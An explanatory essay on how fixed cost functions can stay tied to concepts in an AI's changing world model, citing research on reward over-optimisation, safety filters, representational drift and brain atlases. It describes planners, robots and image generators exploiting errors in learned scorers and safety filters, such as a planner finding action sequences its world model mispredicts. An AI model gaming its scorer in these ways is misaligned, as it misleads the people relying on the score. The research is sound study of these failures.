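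Joy peaks at 0.68 when the planner considers eight candidates. With 100 candidates, the family is already slightly worse off than if the robot had picked a plan at random.

This happens because the errors are rare and large. An error that added the same amount to every plan would not change their ranking, so it would do no harm. If the errors and the real differences in joy followed independent bell curves of equal width, error would account for about half of the chosen plan's scoring advantage over an average plan, whether the planner drew 10 candidates or 10,000. The other half would be real, so the family's joy would keep rising with more search. The danger therefore depends on what kind of errors real detectors make.

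### Images made to excite a neuron

Neuroscientists have run searches of this kind on living brains. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, recorded from neurons in macaques' inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. They began with 40 random grey textures. For each new round, a computer kept the 10 images that produced the strongest response unchanged and made 30 new ones by mixing and mutating the codes that had generated the earlier images. They repeated this for up to 250 rounds.

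The neuron's strongest responses to evolved and natural images differed significantly in 25 of 46 experiments, and the evolved images produced the stronger response in 24 of those 25. For one neuron, the natural images that produced the strongest responses, out of 2,550, included several of monkeys' heads and torsos. The images evolved for that neuron showed a brown shape topped by a pinkish patch with dark spots.

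MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test* describes a 2019 study by Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo, who used a computer model of the visual system to design images for neurons in V4, an intermediate visual area. The neurons were about 40% more active when monkeys saw these images than when they saw natural ones.

These neurons are not innate detectors, and a strong response is not necessarily a mistake. Most don't represent anything we have a name for. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds across the visual hierarchy* describes a neuron that responds strongly to a centipede, a truck and a bridge. But the experiments show that a search can find inputs that excite a neuron more than thousands of natural images do. When Ponce and colleagues tried their method on an artificial network, the evolved images often produced stronger responses than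 any of more than 1.4 million photographs. The method needs only the responses, so a robot could find the weak points of its cost module without access to the module's wiring.

The V4 experiments also resemble the critic's problem, because the computer model had to predict another circuit's output. It was nearly 90% accurate for natural images but only about 54% for the synthetic ones. Ren and Bashivan (2024), in *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?*, found a similar gap with a different network, which predicted 85% of V4 recording sites well on natural images and 38% on synthetic ones.

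### Learned scores under heavy optimisation

Developers of language models often train a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and scores new answers. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people, so that they could measure the true score, and trained other reward models on its choices. As they optimised answers harder for those models' scores, the gold score rose at first and then fell.

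Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, varied the amount of data as well, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and picked the best-scoring answer from as many as 8,192. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

gain ∝ √min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K measures how far the search moves the choice away from a random draw. When a planner picks the best of N candidates, K is about log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.4 for 10 candidates and 8.2 for 10,000. Once K passes log M, further search gains nothing and may do harm. More data raises this ceiling very slowly. Taken literally, the formula implies that 500 times as many comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, would raise it by only 40%. Byrnes's frozen classifier would have its M fixed on the day the engineers installed it, while faster computers kept increasing K.

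Image generators are closer to the example of the edited film. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained one against several learned scorers. Training against a scorer of human preference made the images oversaturated. Every scorer they tested led to distortions such as duplicated limbs, or a human body that merged into a bear's head. Given 202 pairs of one clean and one distorted image, the preference scorer rated the clean image higher only 53% of the time.

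Despite this damage, training against the preference scorer raised realism from 0.36 to 0.45 on a separate benchmark. Adding a scorer built from about 200 examples of clean and distorted images raised it to 0.58.

A robot's planner can also exploit errors in the world model. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested planners that use the cross-entropy method described earlier, with 300 candidates in each of 30 rounds. In a task of steering through a door between two rooms, success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds and fell to 39% after 30, although the predicted cost kept falling. The cost was only a distance to the goal, so the planner was finding action sequences whose results the world model mispredicted. Some of these errors came from faulty position labels in the training data.

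In seven of 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier round had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%.

### Caution, limits and repairs

An engineer could add a penalty for plans that look unfamiliar. Byrnes sees some promise in this, but warns that the obvious versions would also stop an agent from learning new things or doing research. Unfamiliar plans may also be hard to spot. Tian and colleagues tried several measures of novelty on the predicted states, and the best scored 0.63, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The planner had already selected predictions that looked like ordinary scenes near the goal.

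A different check worked much better, raising success in the two-room task to 76%. They trained a small network to estimate the total movement between each pair of predicted states, and penalised plans whose actions did not match the estimate. This works because the planner's proposed actions are known exactly, so the estimate can be compared with them. With a joy classifier, there is no such known quantity to compare with the score.

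The engineer could instead train several classifiers and distrust any plan on which they disagree. Aouad and colleagues cite evidence that such methods reduce over-optimisation. But Wahi points out that a panel of evaluators can share the same bias, and Hong and colleagues still got distorted images when they combined two scorers. If all the robot's classifiers learned from the same video frames, the same film might fool them all.

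Limiting the search would work in the family example if the engineer knew to stop at eight candidates. More generally, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed, imperfect goal about outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe, but limiting its capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces something valuable. To find that limit, an engineer needs a measure of joy other than the classifier's score, which keeps rising after the family's joy has begun to fall.

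A limit also doesn't help if the error is common. In another of Wahi's examples, the most common output gets a score of 0.90 although its true value is zero. If the classifier overrated doing nothing in the same way, a robot that considered only 10 plans would do nothing 99.9% of the time.

Search is harder to limit in LeCun's design because the actor can follow the gradient of the cost instead of drawing candidates at random. Hong and colleagues mention an earlier hypothesis that image generators trained with such gradients are more prone to exploiting their scorers. Counting candidates would then understate how hard the agent was searching.

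The remaining reply is that developers can keep correcting the classifier. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining a reward model on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the last. Developers do make such corrections in practice. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) combines a preference scorer trained on about five million votes with a penalty for the kinds of exploitation the researchers had observed. Such a penalty covers only what somebody has already noticed, and developers could not add even that to an immutable cost. An image generator's mistakes are also easy to see and discard, unlike those of a robot that straps people to their beds.

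### Why people seldom look for such errors

People also have fixed drives and can plan, yet most don't spend their lives trying to trick their own reward circuits. Rats will do something close to this if given the means. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains and let the animals press a lever for brief pulses of current. When the electrode was in certain places, especially the septal area near the front of the brain, the rats pressed hundreds of times an hour. In 1965 Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy gave rats a short daily session in which they could press for food or for stimulation. Some neglected the food to the point of starvation.

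These rats had to feel the current before they pressed for more of it. Byrnes similarly says that he isn't trying to get heroin, though he presumably expects it to feel very good. He has never taken it, so no reward has trained the part of his brain that corresponds to the critic to value it. That part probably gives the idea a bad score instead, because of what he has learned about addiction.

LeCun's agent would have less of this protection, because its planner applies the intrinsic cost directly to predicted states. If the world model can predict what the edited film would look like, the frozen classifier can give that film a high score before the robot has watched one. Brains may do something similar in simple cases, as when the salt-starved rats ran to a lever they had always avoided. But people imagine unfamiliar sensations only vaguely, and they can't test 10,000 imagined pictures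 on their own visual neurons in an afternoon.

People also search this way, but more slowly and often on each other. A company that tests hundreds of snack recipes and keeps the one that sells best is searching for whatever its customers' appetites respond to most. The customers can then buy the result without searching for it themselves.

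## Connecting a fixed cost to a world model that keeps learning

Even a classifier with no errors could stop working if the latent state it reads kept changing. Take the robot whose latent state consists of two numbers, pain and noise, and whose fixed cost reads the first. Suppose that further training slowly rotates the latent state. In the idealised world that Klindt and colleagues analysed, a rotation leaves the training error unchanged, so nothing in training would prevent it. After a rotation by an angle θ, the first number becomes:

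z₁ = pain × cos θ + noise × sin θ

| Rotation | Silent, trapped person (pain 0.9, noise 0.1) | Happy person with a blender (pain 0, noise 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.90 | 0 |
| 30° | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| 60° | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| 90° | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Beyond about 52 degrees, the blender gets the higher cost, and at 90 degrees the robot reaches the swapped arrangement described earlier. Its engineers could guard against this in several ways, each fixing a different part of the agent.

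### Reading only the sensors

The fixed cost could take its input only from sensors, such as a battery gauge or a thermometer, whose readings keep the same meaning as the robot learns. The world model still has to predict future readings for planning, but the robot can soon compare each prediction with the real reading and correct the model.

This works only if a sensor picks up the danger. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. They trained safety filters, which are programs that override the robot's planned action when they predict a failure. The filters had to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. A filter with colour and infrared cameras succeeded in all 20 trials, while one with only the colour camera let the wax overheat 85% of the time.

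Cameras can't measure grief. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), Roman Leventov's reply to Byrnes's critique of LeCun, suggests giving AI systems data from brain implants so that they could infer unhappiness more directly. But somebody would still have to work out which patterns of brain activity go with unhappiness, so the robot would still need a learned readout.

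### Freezing the encoder

Engineers could instead stop training the encoder and attach the fixed cost to its output. The predictor can keep learning how the world behaves, as long as its predictions use the same format as the encoder's output.

Several current planners keep the encoder frozen. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) describes one whose encoder represents each of 256 image patches by 1,280 numbers, or 327,680 in total. The basic cost is the average squared difference between the numbers for the predicted scene and those for a goal image. *AnySafe* (2025) applies a similar idea to safety by having the user supply an image of a situation the robot should avoid.

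A stable cost can still be a bad one. Suppose the goal image shows a calm family in the living room. If one person's grimace changes 200 of the numbers by 1, and moving a lamp changes 2,000 of them by 1, moving the lamp adds ten times as much to the cost as the grimace does.

Distance can mislead a planner even when its predictions are perfect, so better prediction would not fix this. In an experiment in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a planner used an exact simulator and the true distance of the robot's hand and the objects from their targets. It planned five steps at a time, and its success rate fell from 92% when the target was five steps away to 41% when it was twenty steps away. Distance gives a bad score to any step that leads away from the target, such as walking around a table. *Time-to-Goal* (2026) therefore looks for a cost that measures progress, while keeping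 the encoder and predictor fixed.

Freezing the encoder also limits what the robot can understand. If the encoder represents a woman reading a recipe the same way as a woman reading bad news, the robot can't learn to tell them apart through later experience.

### Fitting a readout from labelled cases

Byrnes's imagined kindness classifier learns from scenes that people have labelled. If engineers train the world model first, then fit a readout to the labels and freeze both, it doesn't matter where training put the concept of pain, because swapping or rotating the latent dimensions before the fit would only change the readout's weights. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025) fits this kind of readout to simulator labels to recognise failures.

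However, labels can't restore information that the encoder has thrown away. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) tested how much this matters. Their planner pushed a ball through a simulated U-shaped maze with a block in a random place. The block appeared only in the camera images, and a safety filter had to stop the ball before it hit the block or a wall.

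Mootz and colleagues compared three filters that used the safety labels in different places. The first was a classifier on top of a frozen world model. The second used the latent state of a world model that had also been trained on the labels. The third had its own small encoder, trained only on the labels, beside the frozen world model. They set each filter's threshold so that it accepted about 2% of dangerous actions. They also built 600 pairs of scenes in which only the block's position differed within each pair, so that the same action was dangerous in one scene and safe in the other.

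| Where the labels entered | Scene pairs told apart | Block collisions accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the frozen world model | 0% | 15% | 30% | 39% |
| Training of the world model itself | 10% | 12% | 32% | 32% |
| Separate encoder | 86% | 3% | 16% | 72% |

The world model's 192 numbers contained almost no information about the block, although it was plainly visible in the images, so the filter that used them could meet its 2% target only by refusing many safe actions. To measure this, Mootz and colleagues grouped similar states and actions into cells. If a cell contains nine safe actions and one dangerous one, a filter that makes one decision per cell has to refuse all ten to block the dangerous one. With the frozen world model, 96–97% of safe actions shared a cell with a dangerous one, compared with 44–46% with the separate encoder.

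A separate encoder looks like the best of these options for an immutable cost, because engineers can freeze it while the world model keeps learning. It also resembles Byrnes's claim that the brain processes sensory input twice, once for each subsystem. However, this encoder takes the current camera image as input, so it can check the next action but not the planner's prediction of how a kitchen will look in three minutes. LeCun's cost has to score such imagined states, so the world model would also have to learn to predict the separate encoder's output.

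The experiment covered one maze and one world model. The statistical guarantee behind the 2% applies only to random actions like those in the recorded data. A planner that searches for low costs may be much more likely than random sampling to find dangerous actions that the filter accepts.

### Keeping the detector as a teacher

Byrnes's learned predictors suggest another option, in which a fixed detector keeps training the readout for as long as the robot runs. The readout's weights keep changing, while the detector, the learning rule and the readout's output line stay fixed.

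Suppose a microphone circuit detects screams and trains a readout of the latent state. If the latent state rotates, the readout's errors grow, and the update rule adjusts the readout's weights until they fit again, so the engineer doesn't need to know about the rotation. This approach has two drawbacks: the detector's consistent mistakes never go away, and a robot that can influence the microphone's input can influence its own values.

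In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022), Jacob Cannell proposes a related method called correlation-guided proxy matching. An innate circuit computes a rough version of a concept. As the agent develops, one of its learned circuits begins to produce a similar pattern of activity. This correlation identifies the learned circuit, and the innate circuit then connects to it. From then on, the agent benefits from everything it learns about the concept.

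Suppose the robot's scream detector has a correlation of 0.7 with its learned concept of noise and 0.6 with its concept of human pain. The method would choose noise. If a second detector, for grimaces, has a correlation of 0.1 with noise and 0.6 with pain, the average is 0.4 for noise and 0.6 for pain, so the method chooses pain. Timing also matters, because the robot can't match a detector to a concept it hasn't learned yet. Cannell expects mismatches when the early environment is unusual, and gives imprinting as an example.

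In a later discussion, Byrnes found this very close to his own account. Cannell put more emphasis on the learned circuit eventually replacing the detector, and worried that a crude detector would supply too many wrong labels. He suggested that the learned circuit should respond only to things that closely resemble the real examples from its training. A circuit for cats could then reject a stuffed toy that fooled the detector. But once the circuit has replaced the detector, no fixed component remains to correct the connection if the latent state changes.

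Cannell also thinks engineers have an option that evolution lacked. They could train some agents in a simulated world, search their networks for the circuit that represents what other agents want, and copy it into a new agent as a sophisticated detector in place of the crude one. This would work only if they could find and recognise the circuit. Another participant asked whether anybody could write the code for such a detector today, walk around town with it and see what it outputs.

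### Describing the concept in words

Some vision-language models, which learn from pictures and their captions, represent both in the same latent space. An engineer could write the sentence "a person in pain" and make the cost rise as the camera image gets closer to it in that space. The sentence stays fixed, and so does its position in the space if the engineer freezes the model.

In 2023 Juan Rocamonde, David Lindner and colleagues used CLIP, a model of this type from OpenAI, to train a simulated humanoid. They taught it to kneel, do the splits and sit in the lotus position by describing each pose in a single sentence. This is much easier than labelling thousands of scenes, mainly because CLIP had already learned from captions that people wrote on the internet.

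The robot also inherits any gaps in those captions. People caption photographs of injuries more often than photographs of somebody quietly miserable at dinner. Written words in an image can also mislead the model. OpenAI researchers reported in 2021 that CLIP classified an apple as an iPod when it had a handwritten "iPod" label stuck on it. A planner searching for a low cost might find that holding up a sign saying "happy family" lowers the cost more than cooking dinner does.

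Leventov thought separate networks could translate the world model's latent states into readable text. Engineers could then inspect the states without studying the whole network. Leventov didn't know how to train the translators alongside the critic, but didn't expect this problem to be insurmountable.

### Leventov's changes to LeCun's design

Leventov's main proposal is a way to balance an agent's selfish and social drives. A module called the Altruism Controller would record how much each kind of cost normally contributes to a plan in a given situation and at a given level of planning. Saving energy may reasonably dominate the choice of how to open a cupboard, but people's happiness should dominate the plan for a whole day. If social terms usually account for 70% of the difference between daily plans but account for only 10% today, the controller would make the robot replan or reconfigure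 its actor.

Leventov admits that the controller could fail or that the robot could tamper with it. The controller also depends on the social terms working correctly. If the robot's pain term has come to measure noise instead of pain, the controller will classify switching off a blender as kind.

To deal with errors in those terms, Leventov proposed adding parts to the critic that judge whether a plan shows sound ethics, science, psychology and other disciplines. He conceded that people disagree about these disciplines, and wasn't sure that a network could learn them from examples. Byrnes objected that even if only one person's opinion counted, that of an imaginary woman called Alice, he would have no idea how to turn her standards into code. Leventov then suggested using a language model to write and criticise plans, and training LeCun's agent on the results.

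Leventov also replied to Byrnes's question of how a fixed module could read latent states that keep changing, and suggested slowing changes to the world model as well. Its upper levels might then change so little over any five-year period that the cost, the critics, the inspection tools and people's understanding could all keep up.

This would work, but it is close to freezing the encoder and fitting a new readout with each release. The robot could still learn the layout of a new house at the lower levels, but it could not quickly learn the kind of new abstract concept that social drives seem to need.

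### Drift in the mouse cortex

Brains don't seem to slow changes in their representations this way. Laura Driscoll, Christopher Harvey and colleagues trained mice to run through a virtual T-shaped maze and turn left or right according to a visual cue. They recorded neurons in the posterior parietal cortex, an area involved in navigation, for about a month. The mice kept performing well, but 60% of the neurons with a strong preference for one place in the maze changed that preference within two weeks, and 80% did so over 30 days. Neuroscientists call this representational drift.

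*Stable task information from an unstable neural population* (Rule, Loback and colleagues, 2020) used these recordings to test how well a fixed readout would work across days. A weighted sum of the neurons' activity could estimate a mouse's position on a given day with an average error of 47 cm, compared with about 1.5 m for guessing. When the same weights were applied on other days, the error grew with the number of days in between. At most 1% of the neurons stayed among the most useful 10% throughout.

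The researchers found one set of weights that worked fairly well on every day, better than purely random drift would allow, but it was significantly less accurate than weights fitted to each day. Changing the weights by about 12–25% per session closed the gap. Rule and colleagues also showed that a simple learning rule could track the drift, using the same error-times-input formula as Byrnes's learned predictors. The rule needed the mouse's true position as its target, which the researchers knew from the virtual maze but a brain would have to get from another source.

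Drift may be quite orderly. Peters, Hope and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*, recorded more than 110,000 neurons in six mice over 47 days, while the mice walked around a figure-8 maze attached to a robotic microscope. The correlation between the activity patterns for the same place fell from 0.47 in neighbouring sessions to 0.12 in the most distant ones. A simple curve fitted the decline:

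correlation ≈ 0.505 × e^(−n/9.5)

Here n is the number of sessions in between, and the sessions were about three and a half days apart. At that rate, the correlation falls by about 60% in a month. Four regions of the cortex drifted at a similar pace. When one region changed more than expected in a session, the others tended to as well, and likewise when it changed less.

Peters and colleagues found that the drift was consistent with a rotation of the whole pattern, which preserves the distances between places. The table at the start includes this kind of change, where a fixed readout fails even though the representation keeps all its information. A cost based on the distance to a stored example would still work if the agent re-encoded the example each time. The researchers also moved the reward to the other side of the maze for the last four sessions, so some of the change may reflect the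 new task.

Other researchers doubt that all measured drift is a change in the code itself. *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift* attributes part of it to changes in the animals' behaviour, such as running, and in their arousal. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* attributes some to changes in how animals sample the scene. Peters and colleagues found that most of the drift they measured remained after they accounted for the animals' movements.

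The amount of drift also depends on what the neurons represent. In *Stimulus-dependent representational drift in primary visual cortex*, mouse neurons responded consistently to moving stripes for weeks, while many of the same neurons changed their responses to a film. But *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex* found that the neurons' preferred stripe orientation shifted over a month. None of these experiments recorded neurons representing a concept that an innate drive depends on, such as "mother" or "spider", so those representations could drift faster or slower.

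Some models cope with drift without a teacher. Haimerl and Machens (2025), in *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity*, simulated neurons that became more or less excitable from day to day while their connections stayed the same. A readout trained on one day performed poorly on other days, but one trained across many days stayed close to optimal. An engineer could copy this by fitting the pain readout to many saved versions of the world model, although future versions might differ from all of them.

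In *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout*, Micou and O'Leary (2026) use the fact that drift sometimes comes in abrupt jumps. If five neurons in a hundred suddenly become inconsistent with the other ninety-five, an adaptive readout can detect that those five have changed and adjust their weights. It would have more trouble if all hundred shifted slightly, because no reliable majority would remain. Micou and O'Leary found that drift in recordings from mouse cortex did not fit a pattern of many small, random steps.

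### Learning that stops and learning that continues

Drift is a particular problem for Byrnes's sketch of imprinting, in which the "mommy" predictor learns only for a few hours after hatching, while the rest of the gosling's brain keeps learning. The spider predictor, by contrast, keeps getting corrections from its detector.

Stopping the predictor's learning protects the gosling from later mistaking a passing fox for its mother. But one reader pointed out that the predictor then can't adjust when the representation changes, or add the mother's voice and smell to what it has learned. The same reader noted that parents go on loving a child who no longer looks anything like the baby they first saw.

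Byrnes agreed that this could be a problem, though he thought brains might suffer from it less than artificial networks do. He considered a predictor that trains on its own output. Whenever it assigns a probability above 95% to the mother being in view, it updates as if the probability were 100%. This might let it keep recognizing her as the representation drifts. But with no independent signal to correct it, its errors might also build up until it responded to patterns in noise. Alternatively, the mechanism might fade and the adolescent goose might switch to a different drive, such as staying near familiar geese.

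Engineers can't assume that a robot that has to work for twenty years will stop needing its pain term. They can either freeze the readout, which requires keeping the representation fixed, or let the readout keep learning, which requires keeping a trustworthy detector running.

### When the agent replaces its concepts

Drift changes where a brain or a robot stores a concept, but further learning can also change which concepts it has. This creates a problem for an agent whose goal refers to something in its old model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this problem an ontological crisis. In its example, an agent that knows only classical physics has the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms are no longer basic objects, its goal may no longer be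 defined.

Goals about sensor readings avoid the crisis because the sensors stay the same whatever the agent believes. De Blanc found such goals unsatisfactory because people care about the world, and the readings are only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate.

He proposed translating the goal instead. The agent finds a function φ that turns each state of the new model into a set of probabilities over states of the old one, and then applies its original utility function U, which scores how good a state is:

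value of a new state = U(φ(new state))

To find φ, a program also looks for a translation in the other direction, and nobody has to label the states. The program tries to make each model reproduce the other's predictions about the effects of actions and about what the sensors will detect.

De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. The best translation from ten runs matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one and split the new middle position almost equally between the two old middle ones, so the agent still wanted to stand at the right end.

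Other goals would be less clear. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand in the third position from the left, which was also the second from the right in the old corridor. These are different places in the new corridor. De Blanc's translation gives the second from the right a value of 1 and the third from the left about 0.5, but nothing in the old goal shows which its designer meant. Something similar could happen to a robot that starts with a single concept of pain and later distinguishes injury, grief and acted pain.

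This method keeps the original utility function and the old model that gives it meaning unchanged, while the translation changes. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and said it would take too much computation for large models. The method also assumes the agent keeps the same sensors and movements.

### Do separate models learn the same thing?

All of these methods would be easier if different networks learned much the same representation. An engineer could then find the concept of pain once and know roughly where to look for it in every later model. Cannell asserts that two networks with vaguely similar designs develop equivalent features when trained to predict real-world pictures or videos.

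Text models provide some support. In 2025 Rishi Jha, John Morris and colleagues translated the lists of numbers that one text model produces into those of another, without examples of matching pairs. The best translations had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the correct lists, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The two models arranged the texts relative to each other in similar enough ways that their lists could be lined up.

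Other evidence suggests that the similarity is more limited. In 2026 Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić showed that common measures of similarity rise with network size, even when there is no real similarity. After they corrected for this, much of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but vision and language models still tended to represent the same items as close neighbours.

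In the maze experiment, Mootz and colleagues trained two encoders on the same images. The one that learned to predict discarded information about the block, while the one that learned from safety labels kept it. These were small networks in a toy world, and larger models trained on more varied data may have more in common. Still, an engineer can't assume that a new world model contains a concept just because an older one did.

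If two models contain the same information and their latent states differ only by a rotation, engineers could avoid a lot of labelling. For a latent state of 192 numbers, an engineer could run 192 sufficiently different unlabelled scenes through both models and calculate the rotation between them. The old pain readout would then work on the new model, though it would keep any mistakes it already made.

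## What the brain shows about how hard grounding is

Most people care about friendship, praise and other people's grief, which they can recognise only with learned concepts. If innate drives are partly responsible, human brains have solved some version of the grounding problem. Researchers draw a hopeful lesson from this, that a solution exists and may be fairly short, and a cautious one, that nobody knows what it is and engineers could not safely repeat the process by which natural selection produced it.

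### A solution exists

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope argue that AI safety researchers should study how people come to value things before inventing new methods. Turner's example is an old thought experiment about building an AI that cares about diamonds. Some people already care about diamonds, so there must be a complete causal explanation of how a brain comes to do so. Earlier writers had instead approached the problem through idealised mathematical agents.

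One reader replied that nobody cares about diamonds as defined by their chemistry. The reader argued that people want a scarce symbol of wealth, and clever marketing attached that desire to diamonds. The objection also applies to kindness. Something in the human brain produces the concern people have for each other, but that concern may differ from what engineers would want in a robot.

In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, Turner sets out three possibilities, at least one of which must be true. Genes may have (1) overcome the problem in a way that engineers could copy, (2) overcome it in a way that they couldn't, or (3) been unable to connect drives directly to most learned concepts. Turner expects the third, and thinks that either the first or the third would be "enormous news" for AI safety. If the third is true, people's love of their friends must come from simpler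 circuits combined with learning, and engineers can build both. A collaborator of Turner's expected that genes guide human values through "indirect handles", and that similar handles could guide an AI's values. One example would be a detector that trains a learned predictor.

The argument has limits, because people grow up in human bodies, among other people with roughly as much power as they have. One critic pointed out that people are much less considerate towards animals, which have far less power. A defender replied that some people do care about animals, and that aircraft can lift a ton using the same aerodynamic principles as birds, although no bird can. But the Wright brothers had identified the principle they wanted to copy. They noticed that birds roll by changing the angle of their wing tips, and built wings that twisted. Engineers who want to copy compassion have only hypotheses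 about how it works, such as Byrnes's.

Byrnes isn't sure that human drives would remain safe in a much more capable mind. When a reader asked about radically enhanced human intelligence, he said he didn't know what such people would do once they could invent every possible technology. He added that our distant ancestors might strenuously object to the way we live now.

### How long the recipe might be

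Byrnes guesses that the human counterpart of the intrinsic cost would take hundreds of lines of pseudocode, or perhaps a few thousand, but "certainly not millions". Pseudocode is an informal description of a program, written for people to read. He says only a fraction of those lines would matter for AI. He also says nobody knows what they are, and that knowing them would not be enough to make him optimistic overall.

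By contrast, he thinks it would take millions or billions of lines to describe everything an adult likes. He points out that people have about 25,000 genes but roughly 100 trillion connections between neurons. The human genome has about three billion letters, each with four possible values, so it can hold at most about 750 megabytes. A list with one bit for each connection would take 12.5 terabytes, about 17,000 times as much. So most of the detail in an adult brain can't come from a list in the genes.

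The same calculation does little to support the figure of a few thousand lines. At 40 characters a line, 750 megabytes could hold almost 19 million lines. The true limit is lower, because the genome also has to build the rest of the body and much of it may do very little, but a million lines would still fit. Byrnes's estimate depends on his view of what the circuits do.

Counting lines can also greatly understate how hard grounding is. Byrnes's formula for compassion fits on one line, but the circuit that classifies someone as a friend is still mostly unexplained.

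Even a short recipe may be hard to find. One with 100 settings and ten possible values for each would have 10¹⁰⁰ combinations. Engineers could search them only if a partly correct recipe worked better than an entirely wrong one, or if experiments on brains revealed some of the settings. Byrnes thinks certain experiments would help.

### Thousands of cell types

Recent maps of the mouse brain offer another way to estimate how much genes specify. Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023), in *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, measured gene activity in the nuclei of about 4.4 million cells from 92 places in the brain. A program kept dividing the cells into smaller groups as long as at least three genes distinguished one group from another. It ended with 4,998 groups, 97% of them made up of neurons.

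The researchers then located many of these groups in thin slices of brain. The midbrain, at the top of the brainstem, had the greatest variety, followed by the hypothalamus and the two lower parts of the brainstem. A companion study, *Molecularly defined and spatially resolved cell atlas of the whole mouse brain*, imaged about 10 million cells and also found more than 5,000 groups, with less variety in regions such as the cortex and striatum.

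Chen and Macosko, two leaders of the first study, have since interpreted the pattern in Byrnes's terms. Their paper, *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026), develops the idea that a learning system can repeat the same parts while innate circuits need specialised ones. They compare the steering subsystem to tax software, which needs separate code for many special cases, and call it a "high-dimensional biological 'reward function'".

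Chen and Macosko cite experiments in which stimulating particular groups of cells in rodents produced thirst, itch, nausea or a hunger for air. Electrical stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus in human patients has produced despair, shame and extreme generosity. These cases link only a few of the thousands of cell types to drives and feelings. The preprint is also not independent support for Byrnes's theory, since they thank him for inspiring the idea of the two subsystems.

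A cell type may have nothing to do with reward. Chen and Macosko's example of a complicated innate circuit is the one for swallowing, which has to activate dozens of muscles in order and keep food out of the airway. That circuit needs specialised parts, but it doesn't have to score anything as good or bad. The atlases sort cells by the genes they use, so they can't show which ones compute a reward. A drive also may not need many cell types. A mouse's AgRP hunger neurons, for example, are a single small population.

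Suppose 2,500 of the types belong to the steering subsystem and a tenth of those help compute rewards. The mouse's reward function would then take 250 lines of pseudocode at one line per type, or 25,000 at 100 lines per type. The atlases are compatible with Byrnes's guess, but also with much larger numbers.

Chen and Macosko suggest that AI alignment may be difficult because developers train powerful learning systems without anything like the brain's large collection of opposing drives. If they are right, a single well-made cost term for human pain would not be enough, and a robot might need hundreds of terms that check each other. So far this is an analogy, and nobody has shown that a longer list of drives makes a machine safer.

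### Rewards that evolve in simulations

Chess programs can learn from a very simple reward. Chen and Macosko give the example of AlphaZero, which received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss and worked out its strategies by playing itself millions of times. An animal can't learn to survive this way because it can't try again after dying. According to Asterisk, rewards for survival or reproduction alone would come too late to teach a young animal anything, so it needs rewards for intermediate things such as food, warmth and play.

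In 1991 David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated this kind of evolution. Their creatures lived among plants and predators. Each inherited a fixed network that scored its situation, along with the starting weights of a second network that chose its actions. Learning changed only the second network, so the first was an early version of an immutable cost. Ackley and Littman did not specify which scores were right. Creatures that gathered enough energy reproduced, and their offspring inherited slightly mutated networks.

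Populations that could both learn and evolve generally lasted longest, but the inherited scores sometimes became inaccurate. If creatures avoided predators from birth, they no longer needed to learn to avoid them, and a mutation that made predators seem attractive could spread without doing much harm.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separated an agent's reward from its fitness, the measure of success that evolution would favour. One of their simulated worlds was a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's fitness rose by one for each step it was not hungry. Thirst did not directly affect fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. After a drink, thirst returned with probability 0.1 on each step.

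The researchers tried many reward functions, let an agent learn from each one, and recorded its fitness over its lifetime. The best reward functions penalized thirst as well as hunger, and agents that learned from them ate more than agents rewarded for fitness itself.

This is partly because a beginner is unlikely to reach the food before it is thirsty again. If the food is five steps from the water, an agent that walks straight there has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of arriving in time, but a beginner that wanders for 50 steps has only about a 0.5% chance. An agent rewarded only for eating would therefore wait a long time for its first reward, whereas one also penalized for thirst could learn to drink much sooner.

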